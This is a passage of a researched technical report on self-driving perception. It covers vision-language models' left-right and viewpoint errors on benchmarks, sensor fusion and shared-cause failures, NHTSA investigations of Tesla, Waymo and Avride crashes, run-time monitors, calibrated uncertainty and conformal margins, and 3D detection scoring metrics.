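The position of an object in a picture does not show which way the object points. Kong, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *LRR-Bench*, tested both skills with artificial pictures, made by an image generator or taken from the video game Minecraft. Each task has 200 yes-or-no questions, and the score is

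score = 2 × (accuracy in % − 50)

with negative results counted as zero. Guessing therefore scores about 0, and a perfect model scores 100. The table compares the best of 24 models, under either of two ways of asking, with ten human volunteers.

| Task | Best model | Humans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the object at a given place in the picture? | 93 | 95 |
| Is one object in front of another? | 90 | 90 |
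| Does the camera keep turning the same way? | 57 | 90 |
| Which way did the camera move? | 16 | 85 |
| Which way is the animal heading? | 9 | 100 |
| Is the animal moving the way its head points? | 20 | 90 |

A score of 9 means 54.5% correct. If all 24 models had simply guessed under both ways of asking, the best result would almost certainly have been at least that high, so there is no sign that any model could tell the animal's heading. The models recognised Minecraft objects almost perfectly in a separate check, so the game's blocky graphics don't explain the failure.

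Telling a model to reason before answering had mixed effects. It raised Qwen2.5-VL-72B's score from 17 to 47 on a task with several pictures in one image, but lowered InternVL2.5-72B's score from 57 to 4 on camera rotation.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. *m2sv* (Shin, Buriek and Molybog, 2026) tested newer models on real junctions. Each model receives a map with north at the top and a street photograph taken at the same spot. Two to seven directions are marked on the map, and the model must choose the one the camera was facing.

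| Who or what answered | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 31.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.2% |
| GPT-5 | 57.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.2% |
| Eight volunteers, average | 72.0% |
| One expert | 95.0% |

Google's models gained 18 points in one generation, so a newer model may already score higher than the average volunteer. Models still have room to improve, judging by the score of the expert, who helped create the benchmark.

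Models did best at junctions with three directions, which are often T-junctions. A crossroads looks similar from several sides, much as a box around a van fits equally well when turned 180 degrees.

The average excludes two volunteers whose answers disagreed with everyone else's. One misunderstood what the marker on the map stood for, so they systematically chose roughly the opposite direction and scored 22%, below chance. A mistake about the frame of reference produces consistent errors, so asking again does not correct them.

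### Another driver's left

Driving requires the same change of viewpoint. Suppose an automated car is heading north and an oncoming car approaches a junction with its left indicator flashing. The oncoming car faces south, so its left is east, which is the automated car's right. The flashing lamp therefore appears on the right-hand side of the oncoming car in the camera image.

The oncoming car is about to turn left across the automated car's path, but a model that uses the viewer's right will report that it is signalling right. A right turn would take it west, away from that path.

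The correct conversion is a subtraction:

direction for the other driver = direction for the viewer − other car's heading

Angles to the left are positive, so the viewer's right is −90°. A car ahead that faces the same way as the viewer has a heading of 0°, and the result is −90° − 0° = −90°, a right turn. The oncoming car has a heading of 180°, and the result is −90° − 180° = −270°, which is equivalent to +90°, a left turn.

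| Other car's heading | Where the flashing lamp appears | Turn it signals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0° (same way) | Right side of the car in the image | Right |
| 180° (oncoming) | Right side of the car in the image | Left, across the automated car's path |
| 90° (crossing from right to left) | Side nearest the camera | Left, towards the automated car |

By the earlier formula, the automated car needs 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h. If it is 30 metres from the junction, it has 9 metres, or about 0.65 seconds, to correct the mistake.

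A system that describes traffic with boxes can do this subtraction exactly if it has the heading right. A language model isn't guaranteed to, and Cui and colleagues cite research showing that these models default to the camera's viewpoint when a question, such as "Is the car signalling left?", doesn't specify one.

### Questions about real traffic

Street scenes give a model more context than Minecraft does, but they also contain more that it can miss. Guo and colleagues (2025) built the SURDS benchmark from nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore. The benchmark's 9,250 test questions cover the orientation of objects, their depth and position in the image, the distance between them, and which is further left or further forward. GPT-4o scored 13.3 overall and Gemini 2.0 Flash 35.7. Both models are now old, but *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), which presents a recent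 driving model, still uses SURDS as one of its benchmarks.

*Drive-P2D* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether perception leads to sound decisions, using 6,650 questions about 1,295 front-camera images, including 1,910 questions about nuScenes images. GPT-4.1 had the highest average, 64.8 out of 100. It scored 67.5 on naming the object that mattered most to the driver, 57.0 on choosing the best action, and only 46.4 on spotting special conditions such as roadworks or an accident.

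Tang and colleagues also sorted faults in the models' written reasoning into nine types. For two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, the three most common were faulty logic, missed visual cues and invented objects. Misjudged spatial relations, a separate type, were not in the top three. This ranking may understate direction errors, because overlooking a turn signal counts as a missed cue. The models also had trouble distinguishing lane changes from turns.

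Better perception scores were only weakly correlated with better decisions. In the two Qwen models, most correlations between tasks were between −0.2 and 0.2. LLaVA-7B, a smaller open model, chose the right action in 45% of single images, but when two images showed nearly identical scenes, it never chose correctly in both. If its success on one image had been independent of its success on the other, it would have got both right about 20% of the time. It was probably reacting to what the two images had in common and ignoring the detail that should have changed its decision.

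Each of these questions used a single image from one camera. A real car has several cameras that record continuous video, which would resolve some of the ambiguous cases.

### Do better answers mean better driving?

*DriveHierarchy* (2026) tested 15 open models on questions and in a driving simulator. One question task was to identify whether one road user is in front of, behind, left of or right of another. Scores on this task ranged from 26.5 to 62.0 out of 100, and the two models specialised for driving scored lowest, at 26.5 and 28.4. Training for driving had evidently not given them a general grasp of these relations.

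The same models then controlled a simulated car in 100 scenarios. The rank correlations between their question scores and their driving ranged from 0.42 to 0.66, where 1 would mean the models ranked in the same order on both tests. With only 15 models, chance can easily produce a correlation of 0.42 but is less likely to produce one of 0.66.

These figures cover groups of skills, so they don't isolate left and right, and some models don't follow the pattern. The 8-billion-parameter version of InternVL3.5 scored higher than the 2-billion version on the relations task (44.5 to 35.2) but lower on driving (0.70 to 1.22). Most of the models were also general-purpose ones that had to produce steering and braking commands without being trained to, so the result may not apply to models that learned from recorded driving.

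The path that a vision-language-action model plans does not always match its written reasoning. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) reports experiments on four such models, in which researchers edited the reasoning and checked whether the path changed to match. In two of the models, AutoVLA and ORION, the path depended more on the presence of reasoning text and its surface form than on the text's driving content. When the researchers removed objects from the images, the models could revise their reasoning to fit the new scene, but the new path did not always carry out the manoeuvre described in the text.

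Benchmark answers are weak evidence about collisions, because a model that writes "the cyclist is on the left" when she is on the right may still steer around her correctly, just as people sometimes say "left" while pointing right. A correct explanation is equally weak evidence that the car will drive correctly. A developer who uses the written reasoning to show that the car interpreted the scene correctly first has to show that the car's path depends on that reasoning.

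*Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) proposes a way to measure that dependence. A vision-language model outputs checkable facts, such as the colour of a traffic light, and the system uses them to rule out some of an existing planner's suggested paths. Replacing these facts with shuffled ones shows whether an improvement comes from the content of the facts or merely from having an extra filter.

The danger also depends on whether the car has a separate measurement of position. In a car like Waymo's, lidar and ordinary detectors supply the positions, and the vision-language model adds information such as whether a vehicle is on fire. If the model outputs "left" by mistake, that conflicts with the measured positions, so other software can catch the error. A car that relies on cameras and a single network may have no separate measurement to check against.

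### Attempts to fix the problem

Training on spatial questions helps, but the gains are modest and often don't carry over to other tests. On the map-and-street test, where guessing scores 31.4%, Shin and colleagues raised Qwen3-VL-8B from 34.3% to 39.8% with worked examples, then to 43.9% with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The trained model improved on some other benchmarks and got worse on others, while models trained on MindCube, another spatial benchmark, scored close to chance on the map-and-street test. Guo and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, rewarding their model for locating objects and reasoning consistently. The model scored 40.8 on SURDS, higher than the much larger GPT-4o, but it is still far from reliable.

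Cui and colleagues examined the source of one such gain in SpatialLadder, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B with extra spatial training. When they combined SpatialLadder's language model with the original image encoder, the whole gain remained. When they combined the original language model with SpatialLadder's encoder, the result was 4.1 points less accurate than the original model. These results are consistent with the idea that the training changed how the language model uses the encoder's output, but they come from a single model and cannot show that spatial training generally works this way.

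Other researchers send spatial information to the planner through a separate channel. *S-squared-VLA* (2026) does this, arguing that models lose precision when they write a path in word-like units because they have to round continuous positions. If 100 units cover a road 20 metres wide, for example, each one stands for a 20-centimetre strip.

*VLGA* (2026) trains part of the network to reconstruct the three-dimensional scene. In simulation, it beat the best earlier model of its type at giving way and emergency braking, where the car has to stop at the right distance, and did about as well as that model at overtaking and obeying traffic signs. These results suggest that the geometric training helped the model judge distances, but they don't show that it can take another driver's viewpoint.

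A simpler safeguard is to have ordinary software, rather than the language model, make the final choice between "left" and "right". In the indicator example, the model would report only which lamp is flashing in the image, and the software would use the other car's heading to work out which way it is signalling. This avoids confusion between viewpoints, but if the detector has mistaken the front of the oncoming car for its back, the software will report a left signal as a right one.

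## Do extra sensors and run-time checks catch a missed or misplaced obstacle?

Software can work out which side is another driver's left only if it has detected that driver's car and placed it correctly. When one sensor misses the car, a sensor of another type may still detect it, so most developers of driverless cars install several types. They also use run-time monitors, software that checks during driving whether perception is trustworthy.

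Extra sensors and run-time checks both catch errors. But fog can affect several sensors at once, and a run-time check has to raise the alarm early enough to help. Neither safeguard helps if the car detects a hazard and then responds badly.

### What each sensor misses

| Hazard | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thin chain across a driveway | A line about one pixel wide | Few, weak reflections | Weak echo |
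| Low sun | Washed-out image | Little effect | No effect |
| Thick fog | Low contrast | Weak reflections, plus false ones from the fog | Little effect |
| Stationary car ahead | Visible, but distance uncertain | Clear shape | Strong echo, easily confused with a bridge or sign |
| Standing water | Resembles wet road, or mirrors the sky | Few reflections, or mirrored ones | No measure of depth |

A chain is hard for lidar to detect because it can hang between two scan lines. Lines 0.2 degrees apart are 10 centimetres apart at a distance of 30 metres, and a chain might be 2 centimetres thick. When a pulse does hit the chain, much of the light passes above and below it, so the reflection is weak and the software may discard it as noise. The gaps between lines shrink as the car approaches, but they are still 7 centimetres at 21 metres, where a car travelling at 50 km/h has to start braking hard.

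Fog weakens light exponentially. Meteorologists define visibility V as the distance over which fog removes 95% of the light in a beam, so the share that survives a distance d is roughly

e^(−3d / V)

Fog weakens a lidar pulse more than the light a camera records, because the pulse crosses the fog twice. With a visibility of 100 metres, 22% of the light from a car 50 metres away reaches the camera, but only 5% of a lidar pulse remains after the round trip. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* claims that low-visibility conditions have little effect on radar or lidar. That is about right for radar, and for lidar in glare, but not for lidar in thick fog. A powerful lidar may still detect the car, though its range will be shorter than usual.

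Radar has trouble identifying stationary obstacles. Relative to a moving car, a parked lorry, a manhole cover and a bridge over the road all approach at the same speed. A radar beam 3 degrees wide is about 5 metres across at a distance of 100 metres, and many older car radars could not measure height, so they could not distinguish the lorry from the bridge. Much early driver-assistance software ignored echoes from stationary objects to avoid braking at every bridge.

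### How fusion combines measurements

Sensor fusion gives each measurement a weight according to its typical error. If two sensors measure the same distance as z₁ and z₂, with typical errors σ₁ and σ₂, the best combination is

fused distance = (z₁/σ₁² + z₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Suppose a camera places the parked van at 37 metres, give or take 2 metres, and radar places it at 35.2 metres, give or take 0.3. The fused distance is 35.2 metres, because the radar gets 98% of the weight. For the van's sideways position, the camera gets most of the weight, because it measures angles much better than the radar does.

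The formula assumes that the sensors' errors are independent and that both sensors measured the same object. The second assumption can fail when objects are close together. Suppose the cyclist is now 33 metres ahead and about to swing out around the van, which is at 35 metres. The radar receives an echo from each but doesn't show which is further to the left. If the camera wrongly places the cyclist at 35 metres, the nearest echo is the van's, and the software matches it to her.

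The van is stationary, so the fused result shows a stopped cyclist. The software also assigns the result more confidence, because the typical error falls from 2 metres to 0.3 metres. The planning software may then direct the car past her.

Matching all the measurements together reduces this risk, because the van must be matched to an echo too. The tracker can also reject the match because she was moving at 4 metres per second a moment ago. Neither remedy works if the radar merges the two echoes into one. The opposite mistake is to treat two measurements of one cyclist as two cyclists, which can make the car brake for someone who isn't there.

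Developers can produce a separate list of objects from each sensor's data and then merge the lists, or they can feed all the raw data into one network. The single network can combine weak evidence, such as three stray lidar points and a faint line in the image that together suggest a chain. In *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (2020), Bijelic and colleagues trained such a network only in clear weather, and it detected vehicles in real fog and snow better than single sensors or simpler fusion methods did. But separate lists make it easier to check one sensor against another. A single network may also learn to rely on one sensor and ignore the rest, which would leave the car with less redundancy than its hardware suggests.

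### What a second sensor is worth

Suppose two sensors each miss 1 obstacle in 1,000. If the misses are independent, the chance that both miss the same obstacle is

0.001 × 0.001 = 1 in 1,000,000

Now suppose that 5% of each sensor's misses come from a cause that affects both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The chance of a joint miss becomes

0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 1 in 20,000

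That is still 20 times better than one sensor, but about 50 times worse than the first calculation suggested. Shared causes account for almost all of the remaining misses, so a third sensor with the same weakness would hardly help. Reducing shared causes from 5% of a single sensor's misses to 1% would lower the combined miss rate to about 1 in 90,000.

The 5% is only an illustration, and developers don't publish the real figure. Plausible shared causes include fog, mud on a housing that holds several sensors, a clock error, and training data whose labellers overlooked chains in both the images and the point clouds. An obstacle's shape can also cause both sensors to miss it. Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, designed objects that software combining camera and lidar data failed to detect more than 90% of the time. A car is unlikely to meet such an object by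 accident, but the experiment shows that using two types of sensor doesn't guarantee independent errors.

The benefit also depends on what the software does when the sensors disagree. Suppose each sensor also raises a false alarm in 1 of 1,000 stretches of empty road, and all errors are independent.

| Rule | Missed obstacles | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One sensor | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
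| Brake if either sensor detects something | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 500 |
| Brake only if both do | About 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

With simple rules like these, a second sensor reduces either misses or false alarms but increases the other. Fusion that weighs how strong each piece of evidence is can reduce both.

### The camera-only dispute

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, bases his case for cameras on false alarms. When Tesla stopped using radar in 2021, he wrote that "vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio). He also argued that because humans drive with eyes and a biological neural network, cameras and artificial neural networks are the way to a general solution.

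In private messages quoted in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), Musk predicted that pure vision (cameras alone) would be safer than vision with radar. But he conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision" and said no such radar existed. Electrek's editor, Fred Lambert, replied that it did. Lambert says Tesla engineers reportedly tried to talk Musk out of removing radar, warning that rain or sun could blind the cameras.

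Waymo argues that each type of sensor covers the others' weaknesses, and that better AI can't make up for something the sensors never detected.

Musk's argument was reasonable for the radar that Tesla had. In theory, an extra measurement can't make the best estimate worse, because the software can give it very little weight. In practice, the software has to detect when the radar is wrong, which is difficult with a coarse radar that confuses bridges with lorries. Given his concession about better radar, the dispute is about the quality and cost of hardware, and high-resolution radar is now common.

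The comparison with human eyes is weaker. People can drive by sight, but they also crash in fog and low sun, and a driver who can't see is supposed to notice and slow down.

### Nine Tesla crashes in poor visibility

Tesla's cars have a run-time monitor, the degradation detection system, which should detect when the cameras can't see properly and warn the driver. NHTSA began investigating it on 17 October 2024, after four crashes. On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). Electrek describes this as the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a safety recall.

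The analysis covers nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or it gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash and seven months after the crash happened. In its document closing the first stage, NHTSA says that, according to Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected 3 of the 9" crashes. By that analysis, the update might not have prevented those three, and the other six would have happened anyway. In March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

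There may have been more than nine crashes. Tesla said that limits in its data and labels prevented it from identifying all crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents.

The most important missing evidence is how often the monitor works. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent on 2 July, NHTSA asked Tesla for the monitor's true and false positives and negatives, its training examples of fog, glare and dust, and how far away the system can detect objects in each condition. NHTSA also asked what Tesla had done since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether this had caused more misses, which is the trade-off in the table above.

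On the same day, NHTSA closed a separate 2022 inquiry into unexpected deceleration in 695,000 Teslas, citing "low demonstrated hazard", according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). On that evidence, a modest increase in false braking may be acceptable if it means fewer missed vehicles, although braking hard with traffic close behind is still dangerous.

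In its July letter, NHTSA also asked for all the material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. Lambert thinks the document almost certainly shows that radar detects things cameras miss, but he had not seen it, and the title alone is weak evidence.

Tesla said in April 2025 that a new "direct photon-counting" method eliminated the effect of glare on its cameras. NHTSA asked Tesla for the tests, and asked whether public claims such as Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" were accurate.

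NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the 24 questions, including those on "Radar Saves Us" and false braking. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* still treated the analysis as open. There is no sign that NHTSA had closed it or obtained a safety recall by November.

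### Gates, chains and flood water

Waymo's cars have lidar and radar as well as cameras, but they have still hit obstacles. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, covers 1,212 vehicles that could collide with chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA had cited seven such collisions from December 2022 to April 2024, and Waymo told the agency about nine more. None of them caused an injury.

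The filing attributes the collisions to how the car detected the object or how it responded. For example, the software could have discarded a chain's few lidar points as noise, or the car could have detected a gate and wrongly expected it to open. The filing doesn't give the number of collisions with each cause, so readers can't tell from it how often three types of sensor missed the same chain.

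Waymo says that a software release of 7 November 2024 made these collisions significantly less likely, but it gives no rate. The last of the 16 collisions happened on 11 December, while the company was still installing the release, and the filing doesn't show whether the car involved had it.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The defect, which affected 3,791 vehicles, is that on faster roads the car "may slow but not stop" after such a detection. Another sensor of the same kind would have added no new information, because the car had already detected the water.

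The car may still have misjudged the depth, which none of its usual sensors can measure directly. A map that includes road height could help, because standing water has a level surface. If the edge of the water is at 12.0 metres on the map and the road dips to 11.4 metres, the water is 0.6 metres deep there. The filing leaves the cause blank, so it is unclear whether Waymo's software lacked a depth estimate or had one and proceeded despite the risk.

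As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars drove, but this was not enough. In May, two Waymos stopped in floodwater in Atlanta, and the company paused service in six cities, according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*.

Avride, a smaller developer that offers rides through Uber in Dallas, also combines cameras, lidar and radar in its cars. NHTSA opened an inquiry into its roughly 200 cars on 6 May 2026, after 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, one of which allegedly caused a minor injury. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) describes cars that changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for stopped vehicles and hit stationary objects partly blocking the lane.

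A trained operator was in the driver's seat in each crash. Avride says most of the cars were moving slowly and other road users triggered many of the crashes. NHTSA reviewed videos of all the crashes, but a video doesn't show whether the software missed an object, misplaced its edge by half a metre or planned to pass too close to it.

These records don't settle the dispute over sensors. The Tesla inquiry selected crashes in poor visibility among millions of supervised private cars, while Waymo's filing counts collisions with barriers among about a thousand driverless cars. A fair test would run the same software in the same conditions with and without the extra sensors.

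### Checks between sensors, against the map and over time

The simplest run-time monitors look for contradictions. Before the car enters a stretch of road, one cross-sensor check searches for lidar points above the road surface that don't belong to any box in the object list. A cluster of such points suggests that the detector has missed something. The check doesn't need to identify the object, so it can work on something the detector wasn't trained to recognize, such as an overturned trailer.

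A second check compares what the cameras detect with the map. If the map records 20 signs and posts within 80 metres and the cameras find only six, either a lorry is blocking the view or visibility is poor. The monitor can test the first explanation by checking whether the missing objects all lie behind the lorry. A car without a detailed map can instead measure how far ahead it can follow the lane markings, although worn paint would also shorten that distance.

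The third check looks for impossible changes over time. A vehicle 30 metres ahead can't vanish between two frames or jump 7 metres in a tenth of a second. If FSD loses track of a vehicle ahead that had no exit to take, the disappearance is a reason to slow down. This check can't help with a vehicle the system never detected.

In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang and colleagues (2020) wrote several checks of this kind, including ones for flickering objects and for disagreement between camera and lidar boxes. At least 88% of the alarms they sampled were real errors. That is a good result for such simple rules, but it doesn't measure how many errors the checks missed. For example, if camera and lidar both miss a pedestrian, their outputs agree and the check that compares them raises no alarm.

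### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Other monitors estimate whether the current image resembles the training data. The basic method treats an image as unfamiliar if the highest probability the network gives to any class is low. Networks often give a high probability to a class even when the image shows something that wasn't in the training data, so this method misses many cases.

Liang, Li and Srikant (2018) improved it with ODIN, which divides the network's class scores by a large constant before converting them to probabilities, and slightly changes the pixels in the direction that increases the top score. The pixel change tends to affect familiar images more strongly, which makes them easier to separate from unfamiliar ones.

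ODIN's test used small pictures of single objects. The Fishyscapes benchmark (Blum and colleagues, 2021) is closer to driving because part of it uses photographs of unexpected objects on real roads. A monitor has to mark the pixels that belong to those objects. Jung and colleagues (2021) used Fishyscapes to test a method that adjusts the network's scores for each class, since some classes normally score higher than others.

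| Method and test | Unfamiliar inputs detected | False alarms on familiar inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic confidence, small pictures | 65.3% | 5% |
| ODIN, small pictures | 95.7% | 5% |
| Basic confidence, objects on roads | 95% of pixels | 44.9% of pixels |
| Jung and colleagues, objects on roads | 95% of pixels | 21.5% of pixels |

These rates are too high for a monitor that acts on every alarm. At ten checks a second, a car makes 36,000 checks an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 5% would produce 1,800 false alarms an hour, and 0.1% would produce 36. A real monitor can ignore anything outside the car's path and, like a tracker, wait until something appears in several frames, but a strange shadow can also last that long. Newer methods score better on these benchmarks, but scores on isolated images don't measure how early the alarm comes.

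Unfamiliarity is also different from error. A detector may correctly detect an unfamiliar object, such as a purple bus, and still miss a familiar one, such as a child partly hidden behind a parked car.

### Calibrated uncertainty and conformal prediction

A network's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the network is right, so nine in ten detections with a confidence of 90% should be correct. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that one image classifier's confidence differed from its accuracy by 16.5 percentage points on average. Dividing all the classifier's scores by a single constant, chosen using separate test pictures, reduced the gap to 1.3 points.

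Such a correction holds for images like those used to choose the constant. Ovadia and colleagues (2019) found that classifiers' good calibration on clean images did not carry over to increasingly blurred and noisy ones. A monitor based on confidence may therefore be least reliable in glare and fog, when it is most needed.

Conformal prediction turns past errors into a safety margin with a mathematical guarantee. For distances, it works as follows:

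1. Collect 999 obstacles that played no part in training and measure the error in the estimated distance of each.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 990th, for example 1.8 metres.
4. On the road, treat every obstacle as if it could be up to 1.8 metres nearer or further away than estimated.

The guarantee is that a new obstacle's true distance lies within the margin with a probability of at least 99%:

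P(error ≤ margin) ≥ 1 − α, where α = 0.01

If the new obstacle is drawn in the same way as the other 999, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is among the 990 smallest is 99%. This argument does not depend on how the network works or on the shape of the error distribution.

It depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the order of the 1,000 obstacles carries no information. The assumption fails if 999 were seen on clear days and the remaining one is in fog. It also fails if the 999 are repeated frames of ten vans, which contain far less information than 999 different vehicles.

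Even when the assumption holds, the 99% is an average. If 5% of obstacles are children, the margin could cover 99.5% of the other obstacles but only 89.5% of the children and still average 99%. Developers can calculate a separate margin for each group if they have enough examples of each.

A margin can't account for a missed obstacle, because an undetected chain has no estimated distance to add the margin to. If the 999 examples include only obstacles that the system detected, the guarantee covers only detected obstacles.

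Gibbs and Candès (2021) developed an adaptive version that doesn't need exchangeability. After each measurement, it adjusts the error rate α that it uses to set the next margin:

new α = old α + γ × (target − miss)

Here, miss is 1 if the last error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. With a target of 1% and γ = 0.005, one miss reduces α from 1% to about 0.5%, which widens the margin, and 99 successes bring α back to 1%. Over a long period, the share of misses approaches the target. But the car has to learn the true distance afterwards, for instance when it gets closer, and the method widens the margin only after a miss. There can also be several misses in a row as the car enters a fog bank, even if the long-run average is 1%.

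### What the car does after an alarm

In a car with driver assistance, the alarm is a request for the driver to take over. In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA asks separately how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility, to alert the driver and to disengage, because the car keeps moving during each delay. At 100 km/h, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds needs 97 metres to stop. If the monitor first takes a second to recognise the fog, the total is 125 metres.

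The driver also has to notice the alert. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" warning from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA has asked why. A driver who isn't looking at the screen is likely to miss a silent warning. CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* reports that a US congressman's letter cites 43 videos of people apparently asleep in moving Teslas. Tesla's cabin camera is meant to detect inattention, but Digital Trends notes that, according to the owner's manual, this monitoring doesn't activate if the lighting is poor or sunglasses hide the driver's eyes.

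On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, and no published report links the crash to poor visibility.

A driverless car needs a fallback manoeuvre, an action that reduces the risk when it can't continue normally. The mildest is to slow down until the car can stop within the distance at which it can detect obstacles. If that distance is 40 metres on a wet road, where braking might reach only 4 m/s², and the car takes half a second to react, it should drive no faster than about 58 km/h. If slowing down isn't enough, the car can pull over, stop in its lane or ask remote staff for help.

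Stopping in a lane shifts some of the danger to other people. Suppose a driverless car stops on a freeway in fog, and a human driver behind it can see 40 metres. At 100 km/h, that driver covers 42 metres in a 1.5-second reaction time and hits the stopped car before braking. Pulling over is safer if there is a shoulder, but the car has to find it using the same doubtful perception. Pulling over can also injure someone, as when Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian while moving to a better place to stop.

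A stopped car can also block emergency responders. The Dallas Observer describes a video of a Waymo blocking an ambulance near a mass shooting in Austin on 1 March 2026. The US Department of Transportation later urged developers to fix such interference, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. A fallback can also come too late, as in the Atlanta floods, where the Waymos stopped in the water.

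Remote staff can recognise things that confuse software, but they usually see the road through the car's own cameras, so glare that obscures the cameras' view may affect them too. They can also make mistakes, like the agent whose wrong answer sent a Waymo past a stopped school bus.

Bad weather can also trigger alarms across a whole fleet at once. If a storm triggers 300 requests for help within ten minutes and each takes one minute to answer, 30 people have to work without a break to keep up. With ten people on duty, the last car would wait about 20 minutes, possibly in a lane with moving traffic.

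## How do tests on recorded data expose errors of direction and position?

Before release, developers can run the car's perception software on recorded drives in which people have already marked where each object was and which way it faced. A run-time monitor, which checks perception while the car is moving, has no such record of what is really on the road. Developers can repeat the recorded test after every software change without putting anyone at risk. How much the test reveals depends on the quality of the labels and on how the score treats different errors.

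### How people label a recorded drive

Much public research uses three datasets. The oldest, KITTI, was recorded in and around the German city of Karlsruhe. *Are we ready for Autonomous Driving?*, by Geiger, Lenz and Urtasun, describes how hired annotators labelled objects by drawing boxes around them in the lidar point cloud, using the camera images as a guide. Each box has a position, size and heading, like the boxes a detector outputs.

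In *nuScenes*, Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) labelled two frames a second in 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) presented the Waymo Open Dataset, with 1,150 scenes and about 12 million boxes in the lidar data.

Labellers have the advantage of hindsight. If they can't tell the front of a distant van from its back, they can look at a later frame, recorded when the car was closer to the van, and give the van the same heading in the earlier frames.

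The labels used for scoring depend on what the sensors detected. According to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), the nuScenes rules exclude objects that returned no lidar or radar signal. Waymo's benchmark rules, on its page *3D Detection*, exclude boxes without lidar points. If a pedestrian is clearly visible to the camera but returns no lidar signal, Waymo's benchmark doesn't penalize a detector for missing her. It therefore leaves out some of the cases in which a second type of sensor would help most.

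### When a box counts as correct

Scoring starts by matching the software's boxes to the labels. KITTI's 3D test and Waymo's both use intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = space inside both boxes / space inside either box

A vehicle's box usually needs an IoU of at least 0.7 to count as correct. The parked van from the earlier street example is 5.5 metres long and 2 metres wide. If its box is half a metre too far to the side, the IoU is 0.60 and the van counts as missed, but if the box is half a metre too far ahead, the IoU is 0.83 and the box counts as correct. The nuScenes benchmark instead measures the distance between the centres of the two boxes and averages the results for limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres.

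Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the software finds. Average precision (AP) combines the two by averaging the precision at different levels of recall, as the confidence threshold goes from strict to lenient.

AP doesn't show whether a vehicle faces the right way. A box turned by 180 degrees fills the same space, so its IoU is still 1, and centre distance ignores heading. When *Contour Errors* (2025) compared matching rules, centre distance produced 8 failures in total, while rules based on overlap produced 50 to 63 among boxes with headings more than 30 degrees off.

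### Three ways to score heading

KITTI's measure, average orientation similarity (AOS), gives each correct box a weight:

weight = (1 + cos(heading error)) / 2

Boxes that match no object get a weight of zero. If s(r) is the average weight of all boxes at recall r, then

AOS = (1/11) × Σ max s(r′), where r′ ≥ r and r = 0, 0.1, …, 1

Waymo's measure is average precision weighted by heading (APH). It calculates AP in the usual way but gives each correct box the weight

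weight = 1 − heading error / 180°

The formula in Sun and colleagues' paper leaves out the "1 −", but they must have meant to include it, because without it a perfect heading would get a weight of zero.

For nuScenes, the average orientation error (AOE) is the mean angle between the predicted and true headings of matched objects, in radians. It contributes one tenth of the nuScenes detection score (NDS):

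NDS = (1/10) × [5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error))]

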